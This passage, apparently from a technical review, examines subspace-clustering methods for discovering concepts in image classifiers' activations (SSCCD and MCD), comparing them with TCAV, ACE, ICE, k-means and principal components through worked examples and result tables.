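A third remedy is to give every vector the same length. Each vector then needs weights with an l1 norm of at least 1, and the norm equals 1 only if the collection contains an exact copy of the vector or of its negative. The best solution therefore pairs or merges vectors, but the objective doesn't determine which ones, so two photographs of different people can be paired as easily as two of the same person. The similarity graph can have any number of pieces from one to n/2, and spectral clustering of it is largely arbitrary.

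Requiring the decoder to rebuild each image doesn't prevent this, because the decoder only needs the vectors to differ slightly. Haeffele and colleagues constructed an encoder that shrinks all images almost to a point and adds a fixed offset, and a decoder that removes the offset and magnifies the remainder. The reconstruction is perfect even though the feature vectors are nearly identical. The encoder and decoder each need just one hidden layer.

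They also trained a small network on 100 points from two parabolas in a plane, an easy clustering problem. When they fixed the total size of the features, all but two of the points ended up near the origin, and those two lay on a common line. When they instead held each feature vector's length near 1, all the points became nearly identical, up to sign.

### Where the accuracy came from

The proofs describe the best possible solutions, which training may never reach, so they don't by themselves account for an error of 2.67 percent. Haeffele and colleagues therefore repeated the original experiments and examined the clean-up of C. The clean-up sets small entries to zero, applies a factorisation method from earlier work on motion, and raises each entry to a power. They applied the same clean-up to simpler methods, with the following percentages of correctly grouped images. ORL is a collection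 of 400 photographs of 40 people's faces.

| Collection and clean-up | Raw pixels | Autoencoder alone | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Yale B, with | 94.40 | 97.12 | 96.79 |
| Extended Yale B, without | 68.71 | 71.96 | 59.09 |
| Coil-100, with | 66.47 | 68.26 | 64.96 |
| Coil-100, without | 47.51 | 44.84 | 45.67 |
| ORL, with | 78.12 | 83.43 | 84.10 |
| ORL, without | 72.68 | 73.73 | 73.50 |

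On Extended Yale B, the clean-up adds about 26 percentage points even for raw pixels. Joint training beats the autoencoder alone in only two of the six rows, both times by less than one point. Without the clean-up, joint training makes the faces harder to group. Vectors from the same person also lay farther from a linear subspace after joint training than in the raw pixels.

The comparison slightly favours the simpler methods in one respect, because Haeffele and colleagues chose the penalty weight for raw pixels based on accuracy. But they didn't adjust the clean-up for those methods, and the autoencoder comparison doesn't depend on that penalty weight. Most of the reported gain clearly came from the clean-up.

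All these degenerate solutions require features that can change during optimisation. In a trained classifier, Φ is fixed and the optimisation changes only C, so it can't lower the objective by shrinking the vectors or merging a wheel with a window. If a few wheel patches reconstruct another wheel patch well, that relation was already in the activations. However, fixed features may not lie near subspaces. As with learned features, a comparison between two ways of computing C is fair only if both similarity matrices receive the same clean-up.

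### Preventing the collapse

Later work on trainable features added a term to keep them spread out. *Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts ½ log det(I + αΦᵀΦ) from the objective, where α is a positive constant. The log determinant equals the sum of log(1 + αs²) over the singular values s of Φ, and the squares of these values have a fixed total. If that total is 2 and α is 1, putting all of it into one direction gives log 3, or 1.10, while splitting it evenly between two directions gives 2 log 2, or 1.39. Minimising the objective therefore favours features that use many directions.

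The weight γ on self-representation still has to be small enough to keep the features' rank high. Meng and colleagues prove that the features keep the highest possible rank if γ is below a limit and if ΦᵀΦ and (I − C)(I − C)ᵀ have the same eigenvectors. When images far outnumber channels, the limit is roughly α divided by the largest eigenvalue of (I − C)(I − C)ᵀ. In their experiments, accuracy dropped sharply near the predicted limit.

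High rank alone doesn't produce correct groups, since random vectors also have high rank. Meng and colleagues give a further condition under which the features tend to lie in separate, perpendicular subspaces, but they can't prove when it holds and rely on measurements during training.

Their experiments used features from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, and directly compared fixed features with trainable ones. The table shows the percentage of images grouped correctly in three collections, with 10, 100 and 200 classes.

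| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, fixed features | 83.5 | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Elastic net, fixed features | 95.4 | 67.0 | 64.5 |
| Ji and colleagues' joint training | 78.5 | 39.2 | 62.3 |
| Joint training with the log-determinant | 97.2 | 77.3 | 69.8 |

The 2017 method ran out of memory on ImageNet. On the other five collections, it did worse than the elastic net on fixed features, and on four of them it also did worse than k-means. The new version improved on the elastic net, but when Meng and colleagues removed the log-determinant, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.2 to 56.9 percent. Strong pretrained features have thus replaced small autoencoders trained from scratch, and the older elastic net works well on these features without training them further.

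Two later papers support the need for such a term. *Jointly Learning Structured Representations and Stabilized Affinity for Human Motion Segmentation* (2026) describes a method that divides videos of people into actions and avoids collapse by maximising a closely related measure of spread. *Learning Deep Modality-Shared Self-Expressiveness for Image Clustering with Textual Information* (2026) reports severe degeneration without the terms that regularise the features. *LoomSC* (2026) addresses the size of C instead. It learns features and self-representation together without building the full n by n matrix, and it came first or second in all 15 comparisons with nine other methods.

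### Concepts from examples and from image segments

The search for concepts in fixed classifiers started from human labels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To study stripes in a network that recognises zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The method records one layer's activations for both sets and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

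The method then measures whether moving along v would raise the network's score for "zebra". For each zebra photograph, it computes the inner product of v with the gradient of that score, which lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this product is positive. A linear classifier can find a direction that separates even two random sets of pictures, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets and discard concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from chance.

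TCAV tests only concepts that a user proposes. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) removed this limit with a method called ACE. ACE cuts the images of one class into segments of several sizes, so a segment may contain a texture, a wheel or most of a vehicle. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the empty area with grey and records the activations. It then groups the segments by running k-means on these activations, and drops the segments farthest from each group's centre. The segments left in each group serve as the examples for a TCAV test.

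ACE finds its groups without labels but still describes each one by a single vector. It also relies on k-means, which works poorly on groups that aren't compact. Dropping distant segments makes a group look more uniform but may remove unusual variants of a concept. The enlarged segments are also unlike the photographs the network was trained on, so their activations may differ from those of the same patches in their normal surroundings.

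### Concepts that account for the prediction

A set of recognisable concepts may still leave out most of what the classifier uses. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by training the concept vectors directly. At each position of the feature map, a concept's score is the inner product of its vector with the feature vector, set to zero if it is below a threshold. A small added network estimates the layer's activations from these scores alone, and the rest of the classifier predicts from the estimate. Completeness is the share of the classifier's accuracy above chance that remains when it uses these estimated activations. Training raises completeness while keeping each concept vector close to the patches that match it best and different from the other concept vectors.

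Their importance measure, ConceptSHAP, divides the completeness among the concepts. It adds the concepts one at a time and averages each one's contribution over all possible orders. Suppose wheels alone give a completeness of 0.6, windows alone 0.5 and both together 0.8. Wheels add 0.6 when they come first and 0.3 when they come second, so their share is 0.45. The same calculation gives windows a share of 0.35.

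Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2021) took a different route in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, which describes a method called ICE. It pools the feature vectors from all positions and images and approximates them by a product of two smaller matrices:

Φ ≈ PS, with no negative entries in P or S.

Each column of P is a concept vector, and each column of S gives the amount of each concept in one feature vector. This factorization suits layers whose activations are never negative. A patch that shows half a wheel and half a street can combine both concepts, whereas k-means assigns it to one group. Replacing the network's original activations with the product PS shows how well the concepts preserve its predictions.

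Unlike self-representation, ICE needs no later grouping step, because each learned vector is itself the concept.

### What a single direction leaves out

A single direction can be enough to detect a varied concept. In the earlier example with channels for folds, red and blue, a red shirt has the vector (2, 3, 0), a blue shirt (2, 0, 3) and a red wall (0, 3, 0). The direction (1, 0, 0) gives both shirts a score of 2 and the wall a score of 0, so a linear classifier like TCAV's could separate shirts from walls. But this direction leaves out colour. If the network's output rises only with the red channel, its gradient is perpendicular to (1, 0, 0), and TCAV's test finds that the shirt direction has no effect on the output, even though the shirts' colour does.

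Methods that have to reconstruct the activations have the opposite problem, because one direction can reproduce a set of instances only if they differ in strength alone. With three concept vectors, ICE could reproduce the two shirts and the wall exactly, using either "folds", "red" and "blue" or "red shirt", "blue shirt" and "red wall". Neither solution contains a concept "shirt". Vielhaben and colleagues saw such a split in their basketball photographs.

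A split also changes the apparent importance of a concept. Suppose shirts contribute 0.5 to completeness and the ball 0.3. If the method finds red shirts and blue shirts separately, with 0.25 each, the ball ranks first although the network hasn't changed. A user could add the two shirt contributions, but only after recognising from the pictures that the two concepts belong together.

The original tests of these four methods mostly used image classifiers from the mid-2010s, such as Inception V3, so their findings about particular classes are now mainly of historical interest. Large pretrained encoders such as CLIP have since replaced those classifiers in many uses, and sparse autoencoders, which learn thousands of directions at once, have become a common tool for finding concepts. Sparse autoencoders still assign one direction to each learned feature, so a varied concept can be spread over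 many features.

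## 2022: self-representation applied to a convolutional network's activations

With SSCCD, Vielhaben and colleagues brought sparse self-representation to the search for concepts in trained classifiers. The classifier stays fixed, so its features can't collapse as trainable ones can. The method has six steps:

1. Choose photographs, for example all from one class, and record one layer's feature vectors for each of them.
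2. Draw a random sample of these vectors and compute C.
3. Discard the vectors whose weights have the largest l1 norms, and compute C again for the rest.
4. Form W = |C| + |C|ᵀ and divide the graph by spectral clustering.
5. Fit a subspace to each group.
6. Compare the feature vectors of new photographs with each subspace.

Vielhaben and colleagues used the elastic net solver for the second step. They explain in their 2023 work that the original l1 method doesn't scale to large collections. They also rejected matching pursuit because it isn't robust to noise and doesn't allow the third step. Matching pursuit doesn't minimise the l1 norm, so a large norm may only reflect a poor choice of helpers.

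### How many vectors the settings give

In the 2022 experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues took two batches of 64 photographs and sampled 80% of the feature vectors. A layer with a 14 by 14 grid gives 25,088 vectors for 128 photographs, so about 20,070 remain after sampling. The final block of ResNet50 has a 7 by 7 grid. For that block they used eight batches, which again gives 25,088 vectors before sampling.

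The sample therefore has about 39 times as many vectors as VGG16's last convolutional layer has channels (512). The ratio is about 20 for the penultimate block of ResNet50 (1,024 channels) and 10 for the final block (2,048). With so many vectors, reconstructing one exactly from the others is not evidence that they form groups.

The number of photographs may matter as much as the number of vectors. Neighbouring grid positions in one photograph depend on overlapping patches, so their feature vectors tend to be similar, and l1 minimisation favours similar vectors when reconstructing each one. Sampling at 80 percent keeps most of these neighbours. On average, the sample contains about 156 other vectors from the same photograph as a given vector, or 0.8 percent of the total. If much more than 0.8 percent of a vector's weight falls on them, the graph partly groups patches by photograph. Measuring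 that share would be a simple way to check whether a group represents a concept or a few unusual photographs.

### What τ and γ control

Vielhaben and colleagues set τ to 1.0 and γ to 10. They describe τ only as the hyperparameter for the elastic net penalty and γ as the one that controls noise. Whether the method really uses an elastic net depends on what τ means.

τ is probably another name for λ, the l1 share of the penalty in the objective of You and colleagues, so τ = 1 would mean pure l1. It is unlikely to be the share of the l2 norm, because a value of 1 would then give almost every vector some weight, and C would not be sparse. A related piece of software points the same way. Bongaerts, in *File rgraph.py*, part of a library for detecting outliers, has an elastic net function with arguments called gamma and tau. Its default for tau is also 1.0, and its default algorithm has the name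 of a solver for the lasso, which has no l2 penalty. This is suggestive, but it isn't proof of what the SSCCD code does.

If τ is λ, SSCCD uses the elastic net's solver with the penalty of the original l1 method. This keeps the speed of the active sets but loses the elastic net's better connectivity. The loss may be small, since the best λ was 0.95 in three of the four collections that You and colleagues tested.

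The meaning of γ is also uncertain. It could be the weight of the reconstruction error, or a multiple of the minimum weight each vector needs to get nonzero coefficients. For λ = 1, that minimum is 1 divided by the vector's largest absolute inner product with any other vector. The function in Bongaerts's file has a switch called gamma_nz, where "nz" may well stand for "nonzero", which would fit the second reading.

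The two readings give similar results for most feature vectors. If all vectors have length 1 and λ = 1, a vector whose largest inner product is 0.9 has a minimum of 1.11, so the second reading gives a weight of 11.1 instead of 10. The weight stays below 50 as long as the largest inner product is above 0.2. In 2023, Vielhaben and colleagues found that their results were not sensitive to γ between 5 and 50, and they chose 10 because it minimised computation time. The difference matters mainly for isolated vectors, which the third step is supposed to remove.

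### Why a large l1 norm marks an outlier

Suppose all vectors have length 1 and φ_j is exactly a weighted sum of other vectors. Then the inner product of φ_j with itself, which is 1, equals the same weighted sum of those vectors' inner products with φ_j. If none of those inner products is larger than a in absolute value, the absolute values of the weights must add up to at least 1/a.

For a wheel patch that has an inner product of 0.95 with another wheel patch, the lower bound on the sum of the weights is therefore only 1.05. A random direction in 512 channels typically has an inner product of at most about 0.2 with any of 20,000 vectors, so its weights must add up to at least about 5. Reconstructing it requires combining many poorly matching vectors whose unwanted parts cancel.

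But SSCCD allows a reconstruction error, which weakens the argument. Setting all weights to zero gives an objective value of γ/2, so the best solution never has an l1 norm above γ/2. With γ = 10 this limit is 5, which is below the threshold of about 5.7 that Soltanolkotabi and Candès's formula gives for a pool of this size, so their fixed threshold would never remove anything.

The table shows how the norm changes with isolation for a vector in a plane with only two helpers, one on each side at the same angle.

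| Angle to the helpers | Exact reconstruction | γ = 10 | γ = 10 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18° | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 60° | 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 78° | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 84° | 10 | 0 | 9 |

When γ is set to a multiple of its minimum, the norm always rises as a vector becomes more isolated. When γ is fixed at 10, the norm rises until the vectors used to reconstruct it are 78 degrees away, then falls to zero because the improvement in fit no longer outweighs the penalty on the weights. The most isolated vector would then have the smallest norm and stay in the pool. Such cases are probably rare among 20,000 feature vectors without negative entries, because the terms in their inner products can't cancel and most of the vectors have much closer neighbours.

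Vielhaben and colleagues set the threshold empirically at the 75th percentile of the norms. This removes the quarter of the vectors with the largest norms, or about 5,020 of 20,070. A percentile threshold works on either scale of norms, but this one always removes a quarter of the vectors, however many are outliers.

The step could delete every example of a small, varied concept. If emergency lights fill five grid positions in each photograph of a police van, for instance, they make up only about 2.5 percent of the sample, and all of them could be removed. The step may also delete the rarer variants of a larger concept, which makes the remaining group look less varied than the full set of activations. A patch that mixes two common concepts often has a small norm, so it can remain in the sample and connect two groups.

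The remaining vectors need new weights because some of the vectors used to represent them have been discarded. With fewer vectors to choose from, none can get a better value of the objective than before, and some may get a much worse one. A rare variant whose representation depended on a discarded vector may now have to use vectors from another concept.

### From groups to concept maps

After spectral clustering assigns every remaining vector to a group, SSCCD runs principal component analysis on each group and uses the first few components as the basis of that group's concept subspace.

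The number of components is the group's intrinsic dimension. Vielhaben and colleagues estimate it with a rule that Fukunaga and Olsen published in 1971, which counts the components whose variance exceeds a set fraction of the largest variance. The estimate depends on the fraction chosen. If the variances are 100, 40, 12, 6, 3 and 1, a threshold of 5 percent gives four dimensions and a threshold of 10 percent gives three.

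The analysis also has to keep the group's average, which standard software subtracts before computing the components. For a group around (5, 0, 0) that varies only in the third coordinate, subtracting the average leaves just the direction (0, 0, 1). The vector (5, 0, 1) belongs to the group but lies 79 degrees from that direction. Activations without negative entries usually have a large average, so a subspace through the origin has to include it.

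Vielhaben and colleagues justify the fit by saying that all vectors in a cluster lie in a linear subspace by construction, but this is true only if the clustering is correct. Spectral clustering always returns the requested number of groups, even when they fit subspaces poorly, and vectors placed in the wrong group can add dimensions to that group's subspace.

The concepts they found were fairly large, averaging 44.2 dimensions in their 2023 experiments on a ResNet50 with 2,048 channels in the last layer. For a subspace of that size, Elhamifar and Vidal's angle condition can hold only if every other subspace is more than 81 degrees away. A concept with 44 dimensions might really vary in that many ways, or it might be a mixture of several smaller concepts.

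To find a concept in a new photograph, SSCCD computes the principal angle between each feature vector and the concept subspace. A vector spans a line, so there is only one such angle. Its cosine is the length of the vector's projection onto the subspace divided by the vector's length.

In the earlier example with channels for folds, red and blue, the red shirt (2, 3, 0) and the blue shirt (2, 0, 3) span a plane. A purple shirt at (2, 2, 2) is 8 degrees from this plane and the red wall at (0, 3, 0) is 29 degrees from it, so a threshold of 15 degrees would accept the purple shirt and reject the wall. Vielhaben and colleagues use a separate threshold angle for each concept.

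The angles for all grid positions form a concept map, which is then enlarged to the size of the photograph. Since an angle doesn't depend on a vector's length, a faint trace of a shirt counts as much as a clear one. The enlarged map also lacks fine detail, especially in the final block of ResNet50, where neighbouring grid positions are 32 pixels apart.

### How relevant a concept is

Vielhaben and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to measure how much a concept affects the classification, since a map shows only where the concept occurs. This existing method divides the network's output among the input pixels. It changes a neutral image into the photograph in steps and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. Here, the neutral image was the average of the dataset, and there were 200 steps. A concept's relevance in one photograph is the sum of the pixels' shares over the region where the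 concept's angle is below the threshold. Its relevance for a class is the average over photographs.

They compared Integrated Gradients with PredDiff, which covers a region with material drawn from training images and measures the change in the output. They applied both methods to the pixels and to the feature layer, then compared the resulting concept rankings. Across 42 random ImageNet classes, the median rank correlation was 1.0 between the two Integrated Gradients rankings and 0.9 between every other pair. With five concepts, a correlation of 0.9 means that two neighbours in the ranking have swapped places.

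So the order hardly depends on the method, but all four scores use the same regions and measure the contribution of those regions rather than of the concept subspace. If the network responds to a shadow beneath the wheels, the scores attribute that response to the wheel concept. A large region also has more pixels to add up than a small one.

### Several dimensions compared with one

Vielhaben and colleagues tested whether it helps to give each concept several dimensions, using the last convolutional layer of VGG16. They compared SSCCD with principal components computed from all the feature vectors, where each component counts as one concept. They chose three classes with varied photographs (basketball, mobile home and electric locomotive) and three with more uniform ones (golden retriever, African grey parrot and Indian elephant).

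The principal components gave more consistent concepts for the uniform classes than for the varied ones. In the basketball class, single directions split the shirts, so a useful group has to contain shirts of several colours. The graph has to connect these shirts, either directly or through shirts of intermediate colours.

In a third version, Vielhaben and colleagues kept SSCCD's groups but reduced each subspace to its first principal component. They judged that these one-dimensional concepts could still be useful, because each showed the dominant aspect of its group and closely related directions no longer appeared as separate concepts. This suggests that the advantage over plain principal components comes partly from grouping the vectors first, and not only from the number of dimensions.

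The evidence consists of concept maps for six selected classes, which the reader has to judge by eye. The maps show that the groups can be more coherent than single components, but they don't measure how much edge weight crosses between groups.

### Police vans and the number of groups

The police van class is a more direct test of the graph because Vielhaben and colleagues varied the number of groups while keeping C fixed. For VGG16, the largest gap in the Laplacian's eigenvalues gave only two groups. They set the number to five in advance for their main comparison and also tried every number from two to seven. As the number rose, some new concepts appeared and others split into finer ones.

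The eigengap of two means that the graph did not consist of five nearly separate pieces, but not that the finer groups are arbitrary. Suppose four large groups of equal size form two pairs, such as wheels with windows and street with buildings. Each vector puts 60 percent of its edge weight on its own group, 35 percent on the other group in its pair and 5 percent on the other pair, spread evenly within each group.

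The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.10, 0.75 and 0.75, and the rest are close to 1. The largest jump comes after the second eigenvalue, so the rule gives two groups, even though every vector has most of its weight in its own one of the four groups. If the share of weight going to the other pair of groups stays at 5 percent, the rule gives four groups only when more than 70 percent of the weight stays within each group. Spectral clustering would still find all four if the user set the number of groups to four.

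The police van graph may have a clear coarse division with weaker divisions inside it. If so, there is no single correct number of concepts, and five is a choice about how much detail to show. The maps can help a user make that choice, but the eigenvalues don't support five over four or six.

The number of groups also affects comparisons between networks. With five groups each, ResNet50 had a group for emergency lights and VGG16 did not, but with more than five, VGG16 had one too. The feature vectors for the lights were present in both cases, so the lack of a group at five is weak evidence about whether VGG16 had learned the concept. VGG16's separate groups for windows and livery, which ResNet50 combined, could also depend on the number of groups.

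The groups also depended on the layer. In the penultimate block of ResNet50, they corresponded to parts such as the car body, the emergency lights or the tyres. In the final block they were broader, and the first group covered the whole upper part of the van and buildings behind it. Later layers often respond to larger and more abstract patterns, but Vielhaben and colleagues point out that the final block's coarser grid may explain some of the difference. The layer may represent the van and buildings similarly, or each vector may cover too wide a patch to separate them.

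### Concepts that stayed empty

Vielhaben and colleagues also applied the method to four randomly selected ImageNet classes, again with five groups. For each concept, they showed the four test photographs that matched it best and four random ones. The random photographs help reveal concepts that look convincing only in selected examples. The table gives rough descriptions of the concepts.

| Class | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
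|---|---|---|
| Trimaran | hull, mast or sail, rigging, water, sky | rigging, water, empty or sky, empty or sky, sky |
| Monastery | fancy facade, simple facade, trees, sky, empty | facade, roof, empty or sky, sky, empty or sky |
| Model T | lights, wheels, windows, trees, street | wheels, hood, radiator grill, sky, ground |
| Flamingo | body, wing feathers, legs, head or neck, water | wing feathers, background, water, legs or neck, empty |

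The label "empty" covers concepts that didn't activate on the test set at all, and a few elongated shapes in ResNet50. It applies to one of the 20 concepts in VGG16 and five of the 20 in ResNet50. These groups existed among the training vectors but didn't carry over to new photographs. This would happen if a group was built from a few unusual pictures or if its threshold angle was too narrow.

For trimarans, a type of sailing boat, three of ResNet50's concepts have labels that mention the sky. They may describe different kinds of sky, or the graph may have split one subspace into several pieces, which would look the same. If the user sets the number of groups too high, spectral clustering also has to split vectors that belong together, and a large uniform area such as the sky supplies many of them.

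Most of the other concepts match parts that people recognise, which is hard to explain if the edges were mostly random. But the researchers chose the labels themselves, knowing which class they were looking at, and nobody else named the groups. A person who expects wheels in photographs of the Model T may see them in a group that also contains mudguards and road. Grobrugge (2025), in *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery*, argues that the 2023 version's explanations can be hard for people to understand, which is another reason to be cautious about these labels.

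### Male and female faces

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as sex, age and whether the person is smiling. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on it and ran SSCCD separately on photographs with an attribute and on those without it. They described the five "male" concepts as chin, nose, hairline and two kinds of background, and the five "female" concepts as neck or hair, nose, hair and two kinds of background.

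They then applied the male concepts to photographs of women and the female concepts to photographs of men. A nose concept from one group activated the nose region only weakly in the other. They concluded that the concepts are specific to the features as well as the location, so "male nose" and "female nose" occupy different subspaces.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the figures show the best matches from the concept's own group but a random selection from the opposite group. Random photographs of men would also match the male concepts less well than the best ones do. A fairer test would compare random photographs from both groups.

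Even if the vectors at men's and women's noses do differ, the difference may come from other parts of the face. The network learned to separate these photographs, and each late feature vector depends on a wide area of the face, so information about the beard or hair could also shift the vectors at the nose. SSCCD also analyzed the men's and women's photographs separately, so the graph could not connect a man's nose with a woman's, and the experiment can't show whether the noses would have formed one group or two.

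Across the three attributes and their opposites, 13 of the 30 concepts were background. The researchers ranked the concepts by relevance, and background came second for "smiling". The network may rely on something in the background, but the wide patches and the summing over large regions could also produce this result. Finding several background groups in one set also suggests that five concepts per set were more than the face itself required.

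### Do separate runs find the same subspaces?

If a concept is a real structure in the layer, separate runs on different classes should find similar subspaces for it. Vielhaben and colleagues tested this with 20 concepts from several vehicle classes. They compared the concepts' subspaces using the Grassmann distance, which combines all the principal angles between two subspaces into one number.

In the version from their 2023 work, the distance is

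Δ = √((θ₁² + … + θ_m²)/m),

where m is the smaller of the two dimensions and the angles are in radians. It is 0 when the subspaces coincide and π/2, or about 1.57, when they are perpendicular. Two planes that share a line and are otherwise 60 degrees apart have angles of 0 and 1.05, so their distance is 0.74. Dividing by m makes distances comparable between concepts with different dimensions. However, a line that lies inside a plane also has distance 0 from it, so a narrow concept can seem identical to a broad one that contains it.

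Concepts with small distances also looked alike. In two examples, streets and windows, Vielhaben and colleagues took the most similar concepts from different vehicle classes and applied them to the same random test photographs. The resulting maps marked closely related regions.

The similar subspaces are better evidence for the groups than the labels are, because the runs used different photographs and different graphs, so the similarity can't come from the quirks of a single pool. It suggests that for common elements such as streets, the graph separates enough vectors to make the fitted subspace reproducible. The evidence is weaker for the boundaries between groups, because a subspace can stay roughly the same when a minority of its vectors move to another group. Another clustering method might also find the same street groups.

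### Removing concepts from the photograph

The remaining test checks whether the highest-ranked concepts are needed for the classification. Ghorbani and colleagues had used a version of it for ACE, called smallest destroying concepts. In the 2023 work, Vielhaben and colleagues divide a photograph into regions by assigning each position to the concept with the strongest activation there. They then remove the regions one at a time, starting with the most relevant concept, and record the network's accuracy after each removal.

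An algorithm fills each hole by continuing the surrounding image into it. Grey patches would be simpler, but the network wasn't trained on photographs with large grey holes, so its accuracy might fall for that reason alone. Vielhaben and colleagues plot accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed, because otherwise a method with large regions would have an advantage, since removing half the photograph damages any classification.

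A steeper fall in accuracy does not always indicate a better explanation. A method that assigned the whole van to a single concept would produce the steepest fall, but its explanation would be no more informative than an ordinary heatmap.

In 2023 they ran the test on ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell faster when the test removed concepts found by sparse self-representation than when it removed those found by ACE. With ICE, run with principal components, accuracy fell after the first concept was removed and then hardly changed, which suggests that one concept covered most of what mattered. ACE was at a disadvantage because it doesn't measure how relevant a concept is to a single photograph, so the test had to remove its concepts in one fixed order for the whole class.

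When comparing police van concepts, Vielhaben and colleagues also found it hard to recognise anything coherent in ACE's five most important concepts on validation photographs. On the training photographs, they could roughly identify the van's body and windows, the street, greenery and other background. They suspected that ACE's concepts don't transfer well to new photographs, which is also a problem for SSCCD's empty concepts.

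The removal test depends on the regions and their order, so it checks the graph only indirectly. If wheels and windows both matter, removing one group that merges them lowers accuracy about as much as removing two separate groups with the same total number of pixels.

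## 2023: comparison with k-means and principal components

The 2022 experiments showed that sparse self-representation can find recognisable groups in a network's activations, but not whether a simpler clustering method would have found the same ones. In 2023, Vielhaben and colleagues presented Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), a general procedure that keeps the 2022 pipeline but lets users change the clustering method. Running MCD with k-means instead of self-representation is a fairly direct test of whether self-representation is worth the extra computation.

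MCD also scores the importance of the concept subspaces themselves, rather than of image regions as the earlier version did. It works at the last hidden layer, where it can calculate each concept's effect from the classifier's weights.

### Dividing a class score among concepts

After its last convolutional layer, a ResNet averages the feature vectors from all grid positions. The score for a class is the inner product of this average vector φ with the class's weight vector w, plus a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

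MCD divides φ into one part for each of the k concepts and a remainder:

φ = φ¹ + … + φᵏ + φ^⊥.

The part φˡ lies in the subspace of concept l, and φ^⊥ is at right angles to all the concept subspaces. Taking the inner product of each part with w gives

φ·w = r¹ + … + rᵏ + r^⊥, with rˡ = φˡ·w.

The number rˡ is the relevance of concept l for that photograph. The relevances, including the remainder's, add up to the class score, excluding the constant. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a completeness relation.

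For example, a layer might have three channels, with concept A as the line through (1, 0, 0) and concept B as the line through (0.6, 0.8, 0). The table shows the split for φ = (2.8, 2.4, 1) and w = (2, 1, −2).

| | Part of φ | Length | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Concept B | (1.8, 2.4, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| Remainder | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | −2 |
| Total | (2.8, 2.4, 1) | | 6 |

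MCD makes the same split at every grid position before averaging, which gives two maps for each concept. The lengths form an activation map, which shows where the concept occurs, and the contributions form a relevance map, which shows where the concept raises or lowers the score. In one photograph of a police van, all five concepts raised the score and only the remainder lowered it. Most of the score came from two concepts, one covering both windows and livery, the other only livery.

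Across the test photographs, the activation maps had an average correlation of 0.45 with the positive parts of the relevance maps. The two kinds of map therefore partly agree, but a concept can be present without supporting the class prediction.

The relevance of a concept depends on which other concepts the method has found. Without concept B in the example, A's part would be (2.8, 0, 0) and its contribution would be 5.6 instead of 2, even though the network and A's subspace would be the same. In the 2022 version, the angle between a vector and a concept didn't depend on the other concepts.

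The completeness relation is also not evidence that the concepts are right, because it follows from linear algebra and randomly chosen subspaces would satisfy it too. A concept with large relevance doesn't always affect the classification. For example, if a concept adds 2 to the score of every class, the highest-scoring class stays the same.

The calculation requires every operation after the layer to be linear. It works for ResNets, Inception networks and Swin transformers (which process an image in patches and average the results), but not for transformers that classify from a separate summary vector. For earlier layers, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest replacing the rest of the network with a local linear approximation.

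### The completeness score

The weight vector w can be split in the same way as φ. The completeness score for a class is

η = 1 − |w^⊥|²/|w|²,

where w^⊥ is the part of w at right angles to all the concept subspaces. In the example, |w|² is 9 and |w^⊥|² is 4, so η is 5/9, or about 0.56. An η of 0.5 means that half of the squared length of w lies outside the concepts.

The relevance of a concept for the whole class is |wˡ|/|w|, where wˡ is the concept's part of w. In the example, the parts for A and B each have length 1.25, so each concept has a relevance of 0.42. If the two subspaces were perpendicular, the squares of the relevances would add up to η. Here they add up to only 0.35, and the remaining 0.21 of η comes from the overlap between the two parts.

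Vielhaben and colleagues try to limit this overlap using the smallest and largest principal angles between the concept subspaces, but their limits don't always hold. Suppose two concepts are lines 60 degrees apart, spanned by the unit vectors c₁ and c₂, and w = c₁ − c₂. The parts of w are c₁ and −c₂, which are 120 degrees apart, so |w|² is 1, but the formula gives 3. Two similar concepts can therefore both have high relevance for a class even though their contributions to w mostly cancel.

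The score has other limits as a test of concepts:

- It depends only on the joint span of the concepts. Merging wheels and windows into one concept that spans the same dimensions leaves η unchanged.
- It can be perfect for a useless explanation. A single concept consisting of the line through w has η = 1, but amounts to "whatever makes this a police van".
- It ignores which activations occur. If w = (3, 4) and all feature vectors lie along the first channel, a concept for that channel accounts for every class score but has an η of only 0.36.

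Some of η also comes simply from the number of dimensions in the subspace. A random D-dimensional subspace of a space with F channels contains, on average, a fraction D/F of any fixed vector's squared length, which is about 0.1 for 200 dimensions and 2,048 channels.

### Groups, dimensions and distances

For the main comparison, Vielhaben and colleagues used ResNet50v2, a ResNet50 with weights from an improved training procedure. They chose ten ImageNet classes, including airliner, zebra, golden retriever and police van, and analysed the last hidden layer, which has 2,048 channels. For each method and class, they set the number of concepts so that η reached 0.5.

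The principal components variant treats each component as a one-dimensional concept, as in the paper's runs of ICE. The orthogonal variant starts from the subspaces that self-representation finds and rotates them one by one until they are perpendicular to each other. The table shows averages over the ten classes. The distance is the scaled Grassmann distance, in radians, between concepts of the same class. The last column is the number of dimensions per concept times the number of concepts.

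| Method | Dimensions per concept | Concepts | Distance | Approximate total dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-representation | 44.2 | 4.8 | 1.19 | 212 |
| Self-representation, orthogonal | 44.2 | 4.8 | 1.57 | 212 |
| k-means | 74.7 | 2.7 | 0.83 | 202 |
| Principal components | 1 | 146.7 | 1.57 | 147 |

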